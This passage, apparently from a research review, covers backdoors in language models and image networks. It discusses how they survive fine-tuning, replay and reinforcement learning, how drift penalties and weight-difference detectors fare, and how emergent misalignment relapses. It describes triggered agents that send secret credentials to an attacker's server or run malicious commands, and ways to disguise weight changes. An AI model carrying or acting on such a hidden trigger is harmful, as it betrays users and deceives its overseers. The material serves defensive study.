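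Some of Grond's strength may also come from its trigger, a faint pattern computed to resemble features of the target class. Such a pattern may partly work on a clean model, as with the DOPA attack in federated learning, and no limit on drift can prevent that.

### Direction in place of distance

If the size of the change is a poor guide, a defender with clean weights can examine its direction. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and extract the main directions of the difference. They then monitor whether the model's activations on a new input align with those directions more than they did on ordinary inputs.

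The method detected the backdoors in five language models perfectly. Without the subtraction, using the fine-tuned weights alone, it flagged every triggered prompt in two models but only 41%, 7% and 6% in the others, even with an allowed false-positive rate of about 10% on ordinary inputs. A clean reference can therefore be useful even when the distance from it gives little information.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the method's wider detection rate as 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts, with at most 1% false alarms. It also quotes the stated limit that the method "can only detect behaviors that appear in the calibration data".

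Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a backdoor can be found from the direction of the weight change without its size. A script compared a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, to its trusted base and produced a one-page list of the words that the change affected most. A large language model read the page together with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

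The main backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong host. The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows of the page that revealed the backdoor, the reader flagged none of the 47. It flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed, so detection depended on the relevant part of the weight change.

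The reader succeeded only on full fine-tunes, and only on certain backdoors. It found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, and none of 12 that altered a single character of the host name. It did better when given a page comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks, and flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

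Other results suggest that no single signature covers every backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a detector based on the weights of early layers, but finds no clear sign of TrojanNN, one of the attacks it examines. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that a backdoor is more likely to stand out when the main task uses most of the network's capacity. This would make backdoors harder to see in large models with spare capacity.

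Detecting a suspicious direction is also easier than penalising it during training. Once training has finished, the defender can examine what changed, whereas using a penalty requires identifying the harmful direction before the model has learned the backdoor. AsFT avoids this problem by penalising every direction except the one associated with safety training, but this also hinders much useful learning.

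An attacker can also disguise the direction of the weight change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that rearranging a layer's neurons makes the weight difference large in every direction without affecting the model's outputs. This can hide the change that contains the backdoor. But the rearrangement also moves the weights much further from the base model than ordinary fine-tuning is likely to, so even a loose distance limit could expose it.

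## What happens when the reference is backdoored or the penalty is lifted

Penalising drift from a reference model assumes that the reference is clean and that the penalty applies whenever anyone trains the model. Either assumption can fail. Developers often know nothing about a reference beyond the file that someone else published, and the penalty does not carry over to later training runs.

### Methods against forgetting can also keep the backdoor

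Continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, makes it easy to anchor to a bad reference by accident. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the model's own weights after the previous task as the reference. If those weights contain a backdoor, EWC may preserve it along with the rest of what the model has learned.

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) made this argument in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* and tested EWC under attack. They trained a small network on five handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The attacker added a small grey square to 1% of the training images in the last four tasks and labelled those images as zeros. The first task's training data was clean, but the trigger worked there too. When half of that task's test images carried the square, accuracy was 68.64%, compared with 97.97% when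 none did. This implies that the network classified only about 39% of the triggered images correctly.

When the attacker poisoned only the last task, the same calculation gives 85%. The backdoor was much stronger after four poisoned tasks than after one, which fits with EWC carrying it from each task to the next. But the network had also seen four times as much poison, and Umer and colleagues did not run the attack without EWC. The last task was poisoned in every test, so the results do not show whether EWC preserves a backdoor through later clean tasks.

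EWC's importance values also depend on the data used to estimate them. In this experiment the estimates came from the poisoned training data, so weights that mattered only for the trigger could count as important. With estimates from clean data, as in REFIT, EWC would protect those weights much less.

Some methods for preventing forgetting do not preserve a backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three ordinary image backdoors, including BadNets, in the first of five tasks. They then trained the network on the other tasks with Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's outputs for old tasks close to its earlier ones. All three attacks failed after two or three new tasks. The new images contained no triggers, so the constraint probably never applied to the model's outputs on triggered images. This gap helped the defender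 here, but it weakens output penalties as a defence when the reference model is clean.

Guo and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved under different methods. In a small digit classifier, the average change between consecutive tasks was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, which replays stored examples during later training. A large total drift can still leave part of the network almost unchanged. In a ResNet-18 trained with A-GEM, the 200 neurons most important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. Backdoors that Guo and colleagues designed to persist worked about equally well under both kinds of method in a small image network, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 90.6% when the method restricted changes and 90.7% when it replayed old data.

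### Replay and freezing in a language model

Cui and colleagues compared ways of preserving old skills in a backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The backdoor made it refuse to classify a film review when the trigger appeared. They first fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, which left ASR at 100% and accuracy at 94.30%. They then trained it on mathematics and coding problems in three ways: normally, with some clean film reviews mixed in, and with part of the network frozen.

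| Second stage | ASR | Film-review accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Coding accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| With replayed reviews | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| With frozen parameters | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

With ordinary training, the model lost some of its old skill and some of the backdoor. Replay preserved more of the skill but also all of the backdoor, even though none of the replayed reviews contained the trigger. Freezing preserved both, but the model hardly learned to code. Lamparth and Reuel found that freezing part of a clean model can make it harder for a backdoor to form. However, freezing part of a suspect model can preserve a backdoor that already exists.

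To see how clean reviews can preserve a backdoor, consider one step of clean training. Zhan and colleagues approximate the resulting change in the backdoor loss as

−η · (g_b · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the clean step weakens it.

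Cui and colleagues had optimised the trigger in the table to align the two gradients, whose cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary trigger. The formula does not fully explain the results, because the ordinary trigger's similarity was also positive, yet clean training cut its ASR from 100% to 70%. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the model's last layer, whereas the formula uses gradients for all the weights.

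Replay did not revive ordinary backdoors that clean training had already removed. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the ordinary trigger's ASR was 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4% in LLaMA3.2-1B; after the second stage with replay, it was 0% and 2%. For a trigger optimised only to be easy to learn, ASR rose from 4% to 17% in Qwen2.5-1.5B but fell sharply in the other two models. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that methods against forgetting can preserve a backdoor that still works when they start, especially if it depends on the same weights as the skill they protect.

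### Training without a penalty

Zhan and colleagues' software agents provide a baseline for judging how much harm a bad reference does, because they show how well backdoors survive without one. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent try to send a file of secret credentials to an attacker's server. The developer fine-tuned each model on clean examples for 3,000 updates, then used reinforcement learning for 150 steps.

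| Model size | ASR at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the increase amounts to six prompts and could be due to chance.

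Before fine-tuning, the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in opposing directions in all three models, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would weaken the backdoor. The opposition was weakest in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor survived best. This is consistent with the formula, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

More fine-tuning on the same data reduced ASR only slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates reduced it from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. Starting from the model at 17%, 3,100 updates on examples it had not seen reduced ASR to 2%. One would expect this if clean data stop changing the weights once the model fits them. However, the new examples were also failed attempts at tasks, and that run lasted longer than the one it was compared with, so the examples being new may not be the only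 cause.

The baseline is less reassuring when the attacker has data similar to the developer's. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and fine-tuning the model partly overlapped. ASR was then 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one after fine-tuning, and 44% and 55% after reinforcement learning. Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive. In the main experiment, a backdoor that Zhan and colleagues had prepared to survive later training kept an ASR of 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages, compared with 20% for the ordinary one.

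The reinforcement-learning stage included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. This stage used group relative policy optimisation, whose KL penalty usually measures distance from the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. If Zhan and colleagues followed that practice, the reference was the suspect model, with whatever remained of its backdoor.

The penalty probably had little effect on the result, because its coefficient was tiny and the training tasks contained no triggers. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning hardly moved the weights. Its learning rate peaked at a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough guide to how far weights can move, was at least several hundred times smaller than in fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell from this study whether a longer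 or more aggressive stage would remove the backdoor, or whether a KL penalty towards a clean model would help.

### Relapse when training continues

In the quadratic model, if a defender stops penalising drift but keeps training on poisoned data, the trained model learns the backdoor, though more slowly than the task. Take the earlier example of a clean model and poisoned data, with a curvature of 1 for the task and 0.1 for the backdoor. With λ = 1, the model settles at 50% of the task movement and 9% of the backdoor movement. Suppose the penalty then ends and training continues on the same data at a learning rate of 0.005. After 400 steps, the model has 93% of the task movement and 26% of the backdoor movement. After 4,000 steps, it has nearly all of the task movement and 88% of the backdoor movement.

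If the later data are clean, the backdoor movement stays at 9%, because nothing increases or reduces it. Relapse in this model therefore requires data that support the unwanted behaviour. A customer who can keep sending poisoned examples after the penalty ends can finish the attack, but the risk is lower if the developer continues training on trusted data.

Real models may relapse faster. Kaczér and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty and found that the misalignment became general after minimal training without the penalty. According to the same account, Soligo and colleagues think broad misalignment is easier to learn than misbehaviour in one subject only, because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is a more stable solution. If so, the penalty was keeping the model at a point that training would otherwise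 move it away from.

That explanation doesn't apply directly to backdoors. Soligo and colleagues studied how bad behaviour spreads beyond its training subject, whereas an attacker usually wants the behaviour to appear only with the trigger and includes clean examples to prevent it from spreading. The finding is a good reason to test a defence after its penalty ends, but it doesn't show how quickly a backdoor would return.

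Misbehaviour can also return while the penalty is still on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in 20 internal features of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They found the features by comparing the original model with a misaligned copy. They kept those that could make the original misbehave when strengthened or weakened artificially, and could make the copy behave better when changed the other way. Training then minimised

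L(w) + λ · average of Σₖ max(0, sₖ(zₖ − z₀ₖ))²

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k, z₀ₖ is its activity in the frozen original model, and sₖ is 1 if misalignment raises the feature and −1 if it lowers it. The average is taken over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model can change freely in other ways.

After one pass of training on bad financial advice, a model with no penalty gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions. This fell to 21% with a penalty weight of λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. With λ = 13,000, misaligned answers fell by an average of 93% across six subjects, and the models still learned most of what the training data taught.

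With further passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had applied the penalty at layer 20 of 32, so the later layers might have learned to work around it, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it wrote each answer. The cause therefore lay at or before layer 20, probably in features outside the 20 chosen for the penalty. A new search found other features there that could also steer the model towards misbehaviour. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower when they repeated the longer training.

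The model in these tests had no trigger, and a backdoor defender could not easily copy the method, because finding the features requires a model that visibly misbehaves. But the relapse shows that when a penalty covers only part of a model, training can reach the same behaviour through the rest, given enough steps. A penalty on all the weights has no such gap, but the *Safety Anchor* experiment showed that harmful behaviour can still develop close to the safe weights.

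### Who can keep the penalty in force

A company that penalises drift whenever it fine-tunes a model on a customer's data still has to choose the reference carefully when the customer returns with more data. Suppose the penalty lets each job make 9% of the remaining movement towards the backdoor, and the company measures drift from the weights at the start of that job. After ten jobs with the same poisoned data, the model has made 61% of the movement. If the company measures drift from the original clean weights every time, the total stays at 9%.

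A company that publishes its weights can't enforce the penalty, because the penalty is part of the training loss, not the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can train without it. Publishers have tried instead to build resistance into the weights before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four open models by continuing to fine-tune the models on openly harmful data. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The paper uses "anchoring" for some of these defences, meaning methods that try to make later harmful training ineffective, rather than a penalty for distance from a reference.

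Zloczower and colleagues' explanation also applies to backdoors, though they did not study them. A publisher has to commit to a defence before release, and the person who downloads the model then decides how long to train it. If someone adds a backdoor and redistributes the model, the recipient can still use the publisher's original weights as a reference for methods such as Fine-mixing, provided those weights are clean.

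### What a defender can check about the reference

The easiest thing to check is whether the file is genuine. If the publisher posts a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, a defender can compute the code for the downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the code, but the publisher's own training could still have been poisoned.

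*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pre-training text, then used those three stages to turn the model into a command-line agent. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran a malicious command on about 92% of triggered prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and on 10% when it was a rare string placed in an unrelated task. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run.

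If a defender used the base model from such a pipeline as a clean reference, the reference would be backdoored even though its weights were official and unaltered. Penalising drift from it would help to preserve the backdoor, and Fine-mixing would restore the backdoor's weights if later training had changed them. The researchers conclude that developers should treat the origin of the pre-training data as part of an agent's security. Searching the data is a weak safeguard when the trigger can be a normal file path, because there is no unusual string to look for.

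Comparing the suspect model's weights with the reference's doesn't help either, because the difference can reveal only what changed after the reference, and a backdoor present in both cancels out. A defender also can't easily verify a reference by repeating its training because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the optimiser, the random starting point and variations in the data all affect the final weights.

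Tests of ordinary behaviour can expose a clumsy attack. Planting the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent reduced the share of software problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer could notice by rerunning a published benchmark. A normal score does little to show that a model is clean, since many backdoors lower clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Looking for the malicious behaviour without the trigger is also unlikely to work. After reinforcement learning, none of the agents tried to send the credentials on any of 100 clean prompts.

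Defenders can keep checking for backdoors after deployment. A detector that Cui and colleagues tried, which looks for unusual internal activity, flagged 99% of inputs containing their trigger. It also flagged 10% of ordinary inputs, which would be a heavy burden for a busy service. Such a detector can catch a trigger when someone uses it, but a period without alerts does not establish that the reference is clean.

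Averaging models from several publishers, using the method Arora and colleagues tested, makes a defender less dependent on any one of them. But publishers who collect text from the same public websites may collect the same poisoned text, and a defender who cannot inspect their training data cannot reliably rule that out.
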